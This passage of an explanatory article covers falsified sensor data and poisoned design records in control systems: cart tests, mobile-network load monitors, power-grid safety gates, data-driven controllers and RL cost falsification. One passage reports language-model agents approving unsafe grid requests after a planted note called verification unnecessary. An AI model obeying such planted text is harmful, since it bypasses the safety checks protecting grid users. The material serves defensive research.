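In a linear system, $g$ is the same everywhere, so the second term is zero and no force helps separate the two estimates. On the cart, a push can do so because its effect depends on the pole's angle. The method considers only forces within the motor's limits that should keep the system safe under both estimates. After the push, it updates the probability according to which prediction fits better.

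The attacker added constant offsets to the sensor readings. In the simulation's units, these were 0.5 for the encoder's position and speed, 0.2 for the measured acceleration, 0.9 for the turning rate, 0.3 for the camera's position and 0.15 for its angle. Some attacks affected only the encoder, one affected the encoder and the motion sensor with a two-second overlap, and one affected all three sensors in turn. The researchers ran each case 50 times, for ten seconds each time.

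They compared their method with five alternatives: no defence, three filters that give less weight to suspicious readings, and a controller that ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions. They gave the alternatives some advantages by tuning the filters separately for each attack and telling the prediction-based controller when the attack ended. Some alternatives kept the pole up during a half-second attack, but all five let it fall every time in the longer attacks. The new method failed much less often in every case, and no method failed without an attack.

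Most of that improvement came from identifying and switching off false sensors, which the method can do without deliberate pushes. The pushes helped further, especially when the attacker falsified several sensors. In the two-sensor attack, the version without pushes still treated the encoder as suspect after its readings had become accurate again. The version that pushed the cart stopped doing so sooner and could use the encoder again.

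The researchers tuned the method on simulated attacks, which led it to disturb the system when the probability that a sensor was under attack was between 50% and 59%. When they tuned it on runs without attacks, it never disturbed the system, which is unsurprising because a disturbance only worsens performance when every sensor is accurate. An operator who judged the method only by its performance without attacks would therefore switch the disturbances off.

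The attacker in these tests did not react to the pushes. An attacker who saw the force and adjusted the false readings could make them fit the wrong estimate. The safety check also relies on the two estimates, and both could be wrong if a second sensor also gives false readings. Andersson and Dán have not yet tested the method on a real vehicle.

### When a disturbance is acceptable

A disturbance is easiest to justify in a slow system that operates well within its limits. Small random changes in an office's heating, for example, would rarely bother anyone. The simulated chemical reactor also had some margin, but it is cheapest to run close to its pressure limit, so leaving room for a watermark would cost money even on days without an attack.

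The centrifuges at Natanz would have been poor candidates for this kind of test. Langner explains that even a slight rise in pressure makes enrichment less efficient, and a larger one puts more stress on the rotors. Random steering commands would also be hard to justify in a car close to other traffic. In such systems, a second sensor or a filter on the readings is probably a better choice. Where a disturbance would make valves or motors move more often, the operator also has to account for wear.

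An operator can limit the loss of performance by disturbing the system only some of the time. Liu, Mo and Johansson mention a periodic watermark designed for this purpose. Andersson and Dán's method disturbs the system only after a detector flags a sensor as suspect. This degrades performance less, but a replay that triggers no alarm might never prompt a test, so a periodic watermark suits replays better.

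A traffic junction could check a suspicious queue reading by giving that approach one long green light. This would expose a constant offset, which ordinary watermarking misses, because the false cars would still be counted after the real ones had left. If cameras or other trusted sensors show that the other three approaches are empty, the test delays nobody. An attacker who knew about the test could make the false queue shrink during the green, but the controller would then have less reason to keep that light green.

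## Mobile networks: how many sensors must be trusted

The long-green test relies on trusted sensors to avoid delaying anyone. Control theorists have worked out how many of a system's sensors must give true readings, and a recent study applies their result to mobile networks, where many of the sensors are in customers' phones.

### How phones steer a network

A phone near the edge of a radio cell can often connect to more than one base station. It measures the signal from each and reports the results to the network. The network moves the phone to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal has been stronger by a set margin for a set time. This rule doesn't depend on how busy each cell is. Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing*, trained an RL controller to correct for this by adjusting an offset that the network adds to each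 cell's measured signal. Suppose the margin is 3 decibels, and phones at the edge of a busy cell receive a signal from a quiet neighbour that is 2 decibels weaker. With an offset of 6 decibels, the quiet cell's signal counts as 4 decibels stronger, so the network moves those phones to it.

The controller's inputs include signal measurements, the share of each cell's capacity in use, delays and lost packets. In simulation, the controller gave higher throughput and fewer unnecessary handovers than fixed rules, even with noisy measurements. However, this noise was random, unlike the errors an attacker would introduce.

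Some of these inputs come from phones. In a draft by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, the base station requests signal strength, position and speed from phones and passes this data to the system that trains the load-balancing model. Other inputs, such as the amount of radio capacity in use, come from the base station.

In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) considered what false reports could do in Open RAN, a network design in which third-party applications control base stations in loops lasting from 10 milliseconds to a second. Based on judgement rather than measurements, they rated the danger highest for traffic steering, where false values could trigger bad handovers for many phones, and for energy saving, where the software might switch off cells that people are using.

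### A monitor and a fallback controller

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a learned controller without proving it safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a form called Simplex, in which a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor switches between this controller and a simple, safe fallback. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule.

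The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still bring the system back without it leaving the safe region. The states where this is possible form the recoverable region, which is smaller than the safe region. The learned controller runs freely inside a trigger region, which is usually smaller still, and the monitor hands control to the fallback when the system leaves that region.

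*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies Simplex to path tracking by mobile robots. Simplex kept the system safe in tests with injected faults and in tests where the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the monitor interrupt the learned controller more often than necessary, so the method recalculates the region as conditions change and chooses between several fallbacks.

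The monitor also relies on measurements, so false ones may cause it to leave the learned controller in charge of a network that is already overloaded. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that earlier guarantees assumed a monitor that either knows the true state or makes random errors at a known rate, but errors caused by an attacker have no such rate.

### Outvoting a false sensor

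If two thermometers in a room read 19 °C and 22 °C, and at most one of them is false, nobody can tell which one it is. A third thermometer shows which one. If it also reads 22 °C, the room is at 22 °C, because any other temperature would mean that two thermometers were false. If two may be false, three thermometers are not enough, as in the power-meter example, and it takes five. In general, outvoting $q$ false sensors takes $2q+1$ sensors that measure the same thing.

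Most systems have sensors that measure different things, and a model that relates their readings. For example, a cart's speed can be calculated from successive position readings, but its position can't be calculated from speed readings alone. A cart with three position sensors and five speed sensors can therefore tolerate only one corrupt sensor. If two of the position sensors report the same constant offset, they agree with each other, and the correct third sensor appears to be the faulty one. The speed sensors can't show which position is right, because a constant offset in position doesn't change the speed.

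Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the general rule for linear systems. They describe the state by $n$ numbers $x_t$, which change as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ holds the readings and $e_t$ the attacker's changes, which can be of any size but affect at most $q$ sensors. Let $z$ be the difference between two possible starting states. The entries of $CA^t z$ are the differences it would make to each sensor's honest reading after $t$ steps. Given $T$ rounds of readings, the true state can always be worked out if and only if

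$$\bigl|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\bigr| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

where $\operatorname{supp}$ lists the sensors with a nonzero entry. In words, more than $2q$ sensors must be able to tell any two states apart.

To see why, suppose only $2q$ sensors can distinguish state a from state b. If the true state is a, the attacker can make $q$ of those sensors give the readings they would give in state b. The full set of readings is then equally consistent with state a and these $q$ sensors being false, or with state b and the other $q$ being false.

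Equivalently, the state must remain recoverable after removing any $2q$ sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) called this $2q$-sparse observability in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. Removing any two of the cart's sensors leaves at least one position sensor, but removing four can leave none.

No system can tolerate corruption of half its sensors or more. With eight sensors the limit is three, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost every choice of $A$ and $C$ reaches the limit. The exceptions have special structure, which is common in engineered systems such as the cart. More readings can raise the number of false sensors a system can tolerate, but not after $n$ rounds. The power-grid attack $a = Hc$ exploits the same kind of ambiguity in a single round.

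One way to work out the true state is to search for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. This tolerates as many false sensors as any method can, but the search can take impractically long in a large system. Fawzi and colleagues suggest minimising the total size of the attacker's changes instead, which is much faster but may tolerate fewer false sensors. Checking the condition is also slow. The standard tests require combinatorial time, according to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026). For 100 sensors and $q = 25$, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose the 50 sensors to remove.

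Even if an attacker only adds constant offsets, the operator still needs a limit on the number of corrupt sensors if some part of the state keeps its value until something changes it, as the cart's position does. The survey cites a proof of this.

### One set of readings, two possible networks

Al-Eryani applied the rule to a simulated ring of six radio cells. Each cell has a load reading based on reports from phones. Two of the cells also have a trusted counter inside the base station, which phones cannot forge, so there are eight channels. The model measures each cell's load as a deviation from its target, and a deviation of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe. When a cell sheds load, its neighbours receive it.

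This ring can tolerate only one corrupt channel, although eight channels could in principle tolerate three. The reason is a pattern of load that shows up on just four channels. With the cells numbered around the ring and trusted counters in cells 1 and 4, it looks like this:

| Cell | Phone-based reading | Trusted counter | Possible true load, A | Possible true load, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
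| 2 | 0 | none | +1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | none | +1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.2 | none | −1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.2 | none | −1.2 | 0 |

In A, cells 2 and 3 are overloaded and their readings are false. In B, every cell is on target and the readings from cells 5 and 6 are false. Each explanation requires two false readings. The trusted counters do not help, because each is in a cell between an overloaded neighbour and an underloaded one, whose effects cancel out. The effects still cancel as the pattern grows, so waiting does not help either. An attacker with only one corrupt channel could not create this ambiguity, because three of the four affected readings would still show the pattern.

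Al-Eryani proves a general theorem about monitors that leave the learned controller in charge until the state has left the trigger region. With noiseless readings and immediate switching, such a monitor can guarantee safety against $q$ corrupt channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. If the system meets this condition, the monitor can recover the true state and the usual Simplex argument applies. Otherwise, some pattern like the one in the table lets the attacker make a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical readings, so the monitor cannot act on the unsafe one without also interrupting the safe one.

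The attacker in this theorem can influence the learned controller as well as the readings, because the controller has to push the load into the hidden pattern. The controller must also be able to reach that pattern, which it could do with controls in three of the six cells but not with controls in only one or two.

### Counting only what matters for safety

A monitor doesn't need to know the load in every cell, only whether the network is safe. Al-Eryani therefore proves a weaker condition. Write the quantities that matter for safety as $Hx$, where $H$ might pick out certain cells or add them all up. After the removal of any $2q$ channels, the remaining ones must still determine $Hx$, but they can leave the rest of the state unknown. How much this helps depends on what the operator counts as unsafe:

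| What must stay within its limit | Corrupt channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| The load in every cell | 1 |
| The load in one chosen cell | 2 |
| The loads in two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| The loads in three adjacent or three alternating cells | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

The pattern in the earlier table adds as much load to cells 2 and 3 as it takes from cells 5 and 6, so it can't change the total. Any pattern that changes the total shows up on all eight channels, which is more than $2 \times 3$. The chosen single cell presumably has its own trusted counter, because otherwise the hidden pattern could still overload it.

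Across 32 simulated networks, defining the limit on total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of cases, with a median gain of four channels. It made no difference in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain. The drawback of this limit is that total load can be normal while one cell is too busy to serve its customers.

### Where to put trusted counters

The counting rule so far allows for corruption in any channel, but an attacker who controls only phones cannot alter a counter inside a base station. If these trusted counters are enough to determine every cell's load, the monitor can ignore the phones, however many of them report false measurements.

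| Trusted counters on the ring | Enough by themselves? | Corrupt channels tolerated, if any channel may be corrupt | Corrupt channels tolerated, if only phone-based ones may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, all six phone-based readings can be false at once. A fourth or fifth counter adds no protection against this attacker, though a spare would be useful if one broke.

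The placement of counters matters as much as their number. Even when any channel might be corrupt, two counters in adjacent cells tolerated two corrupt channels, whereas two on opposite sides of the ring, where the hidden pattern has no effect, tolerated one. Al-Eryani's placement calculation showed that two well-placed counters were enough by themselves, so the jump at three in the table reflects where the counters were as well as how many there were. The best positions depend on how the cells connect, so they are not always adjacent. Finding them is hard in general, but adding the most useful counter at each step gave the best answer in all five networks tested.

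"Trusted" here means that phones cannot forge the counter, though they can still change what it measures by generating real traffic. In a separate simulation of this attack, the monitor measured the true load and switched correctly. The network stayed safe with two extra sessions per time period but not with five, because the fallback could not move that much load. An attacker who controls the base station could corrupt the counters, and the theorems do not cover that case.

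Agreement between software agents cannot replace a trusted counter. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five agents by how well their reports matched the others' predictions. When one agent misreported, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when false measurements misled the agents consistently, every agent accurately reported what its data implied, so no score fell below 0.48, and the load left the safe region.

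### Safety or availability

If the operator cannot add enough trusted counters, the monitor has to decide what to do when both a safe and an unsafe state fit the readings. Al-Eryani compared five monitors under one attack on the six-cell ring:

| How the monitor decides | Largest load deviation (limit 1) | Handed over to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one explanation, which the attacker can select | 52.9 | Never |
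| Uses the least-squares best fit | 0.770 | At step 14 |
| Hands over as soon as the explanations disagree | 0.228 | At step 5 |
| Hands over when any explanation leaves the trigger region | 0.580 | At step 13 |
| The same, but without allowing for the age of the readings | 18.5 | At step 18, too late |

The monitor in the first row estimated that the deviation was steadily shrinking when it was actually growing. The load left the safe region at step 16, when the true deviation was 65 times the estimate. The least-squares monitor withstood the attack because it averaged the readings, which reduced the effect of the false ones but didn't eliminate it. This was only one attack, so the result doesn't guarantee that the monitor would withstand others.

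The monitor in the fourth row, which acts on the worst explanation, does have one. The true state is always among the explanations, so the monitor hands over whenever the true state leaves the trigger region, however many explanations there are. It also lets the learned controller run longer than the third monitor does. The last row shows that the monitor must update its explanations to the present, because calculating them takes several rounds of readings, during which the load keeps changing.

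Even this monitor lets the attacker decide when the fallback takes over. Suppose every cell is on target and the attacker makes cells 5 and 6 report −1.2. These readings match the earlier table, so the monitor must allow for an overload in cells 2 and 3 and hand control to the fallback. A monitor that ignored these readings would also miss a real overload that produced them.

The attack now harms availability instead of safety, and how much harm it does depends on the fallback. At the Cologne junction, falling back to a fixed plan caused longer waits than the false queue reports did. For mobile networks, Al-Eryani's guarantee requires a fallback with more power to shift load than the learned controller has, and an operator's old fixed handover rules may not meet that requirement.

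### Noise, fitted models and other limits

Real readings contain noise, so the theorem's "if and only if" no longer holds for them. Too little sparse observability still makes the guarantee impossible. But under Gaussian noise, even high sparse observability cannot make safety certain, because the noise has no maximum size. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise limits the exact counting rule to noiseless systems.

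Al-Eryani gives a replacement for noise whose total size over the monitor's window of readings is at most $\bar v$. Acting on the worst explanation keeps the network safe in any case. To avoid needless handovers as well, the system must satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0}$$

Here $\tau$ is the deviation at which the monitor hands over to the fallback, and $\tau_0$ is the largest deviation at which the operator wants the learned controller to run undisturbed. The margin $\gamma$ measures how much the readings change per unit change in the safety-relevant load after the worst $2q$ channels are removed. In one example, $\gamma = 0.913$, $\tau = 0.30$ and $\tau_0 = 0.20$, so the noise can be at most about 0.046. With more noise, an attacker could trigger the fallback while the network was well within its limits.

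The margin also matters when engineers fit the model to data. Al-Eryani fitted a model of the ring to 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%. The standard test then gave a tolerance of three corrupt channels, when in practice the network could tolerate only one. The hidden pattern depends on the ring's exact symmetry, and a fitted model is never exactly symmetric, so in the fitted model the pattern also affected the other channels, but far too weakly to detect in practice. Requiring a margin of at least 0.001 brought the answer back to one.

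The attacker needs an accurate model too. When the attacker's model had an error of 1%, the attack left a detectable trace in 92% of trials, and when the error was 0.5%, it did so in 76%. This offers some protection, but an attacker who could listen for longer might build a better model.

All these results come from linear models and simulation, and most of the figures describe a single ring of six cells. Real networks are not linear, and phones join and leave them in whole numbers. Al-Eryani claims that the mechanisms hold, but not the exact numbers. The method for recovering the state is too slow for a live network, although a faster method can check a design in advance. The faster method took 183 seconds to find that a 500-cell network with 503 channels could tolerate 125 corrupt ones.

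The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker has no reason to give up a sensor it controls. The assumption is less safe in mobile networks, because someone with many phones could move from cell to cell. According to Al-Eryani, attackers who rotate between channels can defeat networks that withstand attacks on a fixed set of channels.

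### What a learned detector can add

Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to detect false reports with a neural network. They emulated three base stations and 50 phones for three hours, recording each phone's data rates, radio capacity use and packet counts every second. They replaced the true values for randomly chosen phones and periods with values drawn from a distribution whose mean and covariance were 1.2 to 1.5 times normal. The detector examined a sequence of reports and marked suspicious ones before the control applications used them.

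It caught between 62% and 99% of the false data. Longer sequences and larger changes made detection easier. The researchers note that an attacker could avoid detection by making smaller changes, though the attack would then probably do less harm.

Speed may be a problem. The detector took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which the researchers consider fast enough for control loops of 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, but it is too slow for the shortest of these. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes a similar detector and lets the most time-critical applications bypass it, so they act on unchecked reports.

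A detection rate of 99% is compatible with a proof that no monitor can tell a safe network from an unsafe one, because the two results concern different attacks. Alimohammadi and colleagues measured how often a detector noticed statistically unusual values. Their attacker changed values at random, without trying to make the readings consistent with another state of the network. Al-Eryani's attacker chooses false values so that a safe and an unsafe network produce exactly the same readings, and more training data cannot help a detector tell them apart.

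Such a detector might still notice that something was wrong. In the six-cell example, two readings are false under either explanation, so an alarm would be correct in both cases, but the operator could not tell from it whether cells 2 and 3 were overloaded. The alarm could prompt an investigation, but the monitor would still have to choose between the learned controller and the fallback.

### Letting trusted readings overrule the rest

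A trusted reading helps little if the software averages it with false ones. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested this on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar plants. Software, such as a language-model agent, sends a request to raise the plants' output, and a safety gate approves it if the resulting voltage would stay within 5% of normal. The attacker controls the readings the plants send over the internet. The agent and an ordinary gate both rely on those readings, so false ones can lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

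Xia's gate also reads four customer electricity meters that the attacker cannot alter. For each meter $j$ it checks

$$y_j + \Delta \hat v_j \le V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the measured voltage, $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the rise that a model predicts from the request, and $V_{\max}$ is the limit. It then tries out part of the request and compares the real rise with the predicted one.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
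|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent, with residual tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Checks four independent meters and tries part of the request | 3% | 22% |

With more meters, the gate approved fewer unsafe requests but rejected more safe ones. With one meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones, because each extra meter is another chance for a small error to push a reading over the voltage limit. Every safe request in the test was within 1% of that limit, so a gate would probably reject fewer safe requests in ordinary use, though the trade-off would remain.

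Xia also fed the same four meter readings into the grid's state estimator, which weighs all the data together. When both methods were tuned to reject safe requests equally often, 32% of unsafe requests were approved using the estimator and 8% using the direct check. The many false readings outweighed the four true ones, which typically removed only 16% of the error. Giving the solar plants' data much less weight closed most of the gap, but this requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust.

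Attackers who studied the gate did better. One version of the attack falsified the plants' current output, so the model predicted too small a rise and 87% of unsafe requests were approved. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the operator's limits instead of the plants' reported output. The best remaining attack got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 78% for the estimator with the four meters.

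Language-model agents often checked the independent meters without being told to. Across 174 unsafe requests under attack, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. But after reading a planted note that verification was unnecessary, two of the three models approved some unsafe requests. The gate runs outside the agent, so the note did not affect it and it blocked these requests.

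The meters gave less protection when the grid's records were wrong. Local grids carry power on three phases, and a record may list a solar plant under the wrong one. With such errors, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests even with the meters and the trial step. The meters' phase labels come from the same records, so the meters were not a fully independent check.

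## Controllers designed from falsified data

The wrong phase labels in Xia's test came from stored records and weakened the safety gate even though its meters measured voltage correctly. Engineers also compute entire controllers from stored records, so an attacker who falsifies the records can make a controller harmful before anyone switches it on.

### From a record to a controller

In data-driven control, an engineer applies varied inputs to a system, records its responses, and computes a controller from the record. Some methods first fit a model to the data and then design a controller for that model. Direct methods skip the model, which saves effort. But fitting a model also gives engineers a natural point at which to notice inconsistent data, as Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*.

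Researchers call falsifying the data used to design a controller "poisoning". *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) analysed an attacker who tries to make the resulting controller perform as badly as possible. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (2021) studied the effect of that attack on a controller for room temperature.

A system with a single variable shows how poisoning works:

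$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k)$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from a target, $u$ is the controller's adjustment, and the engineer does not know $a$. Its true value is 1.5, so without control any deviation grows by half at every step. The admissible range is −20 to 20. The engineer starts from a deviation of 10 and applies three adjustments, and an attacker replaces the recorded deviations:

| Step | Adjustment | True deviation | Falsified deviation |
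|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | +5 | 5 | −8 |
| 2 | −10 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | none | 8.75 | −9.32 |

Each step gives an estimate of $a$, equal to $(x(k+1) - u(k))/x(k)$. This is 1.5 at every step of the true record and 0.2 at every step of the falsified one. The false values are all within range and fit the wrong model exactly, so every residual is zero.

The engineer chooses a controller $u = -Kx$, which multiplies the deviation by $a - K$ at each step. Deviations shrink toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1. With $K = 0.2$, the factor calculated from the falsified record is zero, so any deviation should vanish in one step. On the real system the factor is 1.3, and a deviation of 1 grows to nearly 14 in ten steps.

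A different choice of $K$ could have avoided this by luck. With $K = 0.8$, the factor is −0.6 in the falsified model and 0.7 in the real system, so both are stable. The falsified model is stable for any $K$ between −0.8 and 1.2, and the real system for any $K$ between 0.5 and 2.5, so the two ranges overlap. To ensure that every controller that stabilises the falsified model fails on the real system, the attacker must shift the apparent value of $a$ by at least 2, for example to −0.5. The falsified model is then stable only for $K$ between −1.5 and 0.5, and no value in that range stabilises the real system.

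### Stable on paper, unstable in reality

Digge and colleagues proved that the same threshold applies to linear systems with many variables, provided the engineer measures every variable. The true system follows $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, and the attack makes $A$ look like $A + \delta I$, which shifts each of the system's growth factors (the eigenvalues of $A$) by $\delta$. If $|\delta| \geq 2$, every controller that stabilises the apparent system leaves the real one unstable. If $|\delta|$ is smaller, some controller stabilises both. The attacker needs the recorded inputs and states, but doesn't need a model of the system or knowledge of how the engineer will design the controller.

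The researchers tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs. The record covered 15 steps with random inputs, and the attack used $\delta = -2$. The design software reported that it had found a stabilising controller, and the predicted response settled. When applied to the simulated reactor, however, the controller made the state diverge exponentially.

The controller still left the real system unstable when the record contained random errors of up to 0.05, with all four growth factors above 1 in size. The researchers also tried other noise levels and found that a large enough $\delta$ still had this effect.

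However, a shift of 2 is large enough to leave detectable signs in the data. In the reactor, the fastest-growing part of the falsified record is multiplied by about −1.6 at each step, so it is roughly a thousand times larger after 15 steps. A range check might well catch that. A simpler test works for any system that settles by itself, such as a heated room. All the growth factors of such a system are below 1 in size, and a shift of 2 takes every one of them above 1. The falsified record therefore describes a room whose temperature diverges even when nobody touches the heater, and an engineer who knows that the real room settles can reject it.

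Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker could succeed with a smaller change by shifting only the parts of the system closest to instability, but they leave this for future research.

### Falsified data with a perfect score

A falsification of limited size can still be detectable, and a falsified record can look normal when each column is checked separately. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives an example with $x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + 0.5u(k)$ plus noise. The attacker replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. These numbers pass any test of the inputs alone, but they are unrelated to the system's response. As the record gets longer, the estimated effect of the input approaches zero, although its true value is 0.5.

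Testing inputs and responses together exposes this attack. An F-statistic, which here reflects how much the recorded inputs help explain the response, was 233 for 1,000 genuine samples and 0.15 for 1,000 falsified ones. With 15 samples, the gap was much smaller, at 7.35 against 0.45. Russo also designed an attack that evades such classical tests, including tests on residuals.

*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* takes this further, with changes that leave a detector's score exactly where it was. Unlike the scores of learned detectors for water systems, this one comes from a formula:

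$$S = \min_{A,\,B}\; \sum_t \bigl(x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t\bigr)^{\!\top} V^{-1} \bigl(x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the residual at step $t$, and $V$ describes the normal noise. For one variable, each term of the sum is the squared residual divided by the noise variance. The minimum is taken over all the models the engineer considers possible, so a low score means that at least one of them explains the record, though it may not be the true model.

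The attacker in this study changes the readings as they arrive, by mixing them together in fixed or varying proportions and adding offsets. The researchers proved that the only such changes that keep the score the same for every possible record are fixed rotations or reflections of the state, measured in units of the normal noise, with no offset. The rotation or reflection must also turn each model the engineer considers possible into another such model. The proof assumes that the engineer knows nothing about $B$, the effect of the inputs.

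With one variable, the only such change is to reverse the sign of every reading. Suppose the true system is $x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k)$. The reversed record fits $x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) - u(k)$ equally well. The engineer might then choose $u = 0.5x$, expecting each step to shrink deviations to 40% of their previous size, when it actually increases them by 40%. In a heated room, such a record would imply that heating makes the room colder. An engineer who already knew the sign of $B$, here that heating warms the room, would therefore detect the attack.

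With more variables, a rotation can mix readings in less obvious ways. The researchers tested their attack on a simulated suspension system with four state variables, again with records of 15 steps:

| Falsification | Size of the change to the data | Largest growth factor under control | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| Random noise | 16.4 | 0.948 | 60,200 |
| Earlier attack, small changes | 1.5 | 1.143 | 3,010 |
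| Earlier attack, large changes | 21.4 | 1.234 | 22,100 |
| Score-preserving, small changes | 9.0 | 0.990 | practically 0 |
| Score-preserving, medium changes | 15.6 | 1.657 | practically 0 |
| Score-preserving, no limit on changes | 23.2 | 2.674 | practically 0 |

Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a deviation that grows by a factor of 2.674 per step becomes nearly 19,000 times larger in one second, unless a physical limit stops it first. Random noise of a similar size barely affected the controller.

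The attack needed large changes to do this. When the researchers restricted it to small ones, the controller remained barely stable. The earlier attack destabilised the system with far smaller changes, but its score was high. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the true model, the design method and the score, and could alter all four measurements. The data contained no noise, and the engineer in the test had not ruled out any models.

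### What a record cannot prove

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that no test using only the recorded data can be guaranteed to detect poisoning if the attacker can rewrite even one sensor's data at will. This is because a genuine record from one system can be identical to a falsified record from another. For instance, the false record in the one-variable example is identical to a genuine record from a system with $a = 0.2$.

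Knowing how many sensors the attacker controls does not help either. In the ring of mobile cells, the monitor could outvote a limited number of false channels because it had a model of how each reading depended on the state. Here the engineer is trying to learn that relationship from data that includes the false readings.

Unprotected data cannot improve a controller's guaranteed worst-case performance, so an engineer who wants such a guarantee can ignore them. If an attacker could have changed an output's data, the engineer also cannot use the record to guarantee that the output will stay within a safety limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the records of every output that has a hard limit.

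### False costs in reinforcement learning

An attacker may falsify the rewards an RL controller learns from, as well as its measurements. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies this for Q-learning, which estimates the total future cost (negative reward) of each action in each state, then picks the action with the lowest estimate. The attacker reports the same false cost $\tilde c(s,u)$ whenever the agent takes action $u$ in state $s$. Huang and Zhu call this attack stealthy but do not test it against a detector.

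Learning still converges under this attack. The estimates settle at the solution of

$$Q(s,u) = \tilde c(s,u) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{v} Q(s',v)\Bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that could come next, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. These are the values that would be correct if the false costs were true. An engineer who watches the learning curve level off therefore has no evidence that the costs were honest, because the agent may have learned the attacker's policy.

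The attack fails if it changes the costs too little. Huang and Zhu proved that the largest error in $Q$ is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the largest change in any cost. In their example, an agent controls the valve between a reservoir and a turbine. The reservoir has three levels, and $\beta$ is 0.8, so the error in $Q$ is at most five times the largest change in cost. The best policy opens the valve when the reservoir is full, and the attacker wants it shut, which would cause an overflow. To reverse that decision, the attacker must change some value of $Q$ by at least 17.66, so an attack that changes every cost by less than 17.66/5, or about 3.53, cannot succeed.

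This safe region is conservative. With the true costs, keeping the valve shut at a full reservoir costs 30 per step, or 150 in total after discounting, while the best policy costs −26.6. If the attacker changes each cost by at most $h$, each total moves by at most $5h$, so closing the gap of 176.6 between them requires an $h$ of at least about 17.7, five times the guaranteed figure.

An attacker who can falsify costs by any amount needs very little access. In the same example, falsifying only the costs at the full level taught the agent to keep the valve shut there. Changing the costs at one level could also alter the decision at another, so checking only the costs of the state where the bad decision appears is not enough.

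The controller at the simulated junction in Cologne had true traffic data from which to compute its rewards. A controller that kept learning from vehicle reports at a real junction would not, so the same invented cars would falsify both its observations and its rewards.

### After the attacker has left

When someone falsifies readings during operation, the harm usually stops soon after the false readings do. The room at 25 °C returns to 22 °C once its thermometer reads correctly again. But a controller designed from falsified data remains faulty, even with accurate sensors, until someone replaces it. If a company installs the same design at ten sites, all ten have the fault.

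On the other hand, engineers can spend weeks comparing a design record with older data, and a false alarm only means running another experiment. A detector at a junction or a reactor, however, has to produce a result within seconds or hours, and a false alarm may trigger a costly fallback.

Unfalsified readings also disagree with a false model as soon as the controller runs. In the one-variable example, the controller responds to a deviation of 10 with an adjustment of −2, and the model predicts that the next deviation will be 0, but it is actually 13. A residual test would catch this at the first step if someone has kept it running. A direct design method produces no model to compare with the readings, but the engineer can fit one to the same record.

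### Four defences, mostly untested

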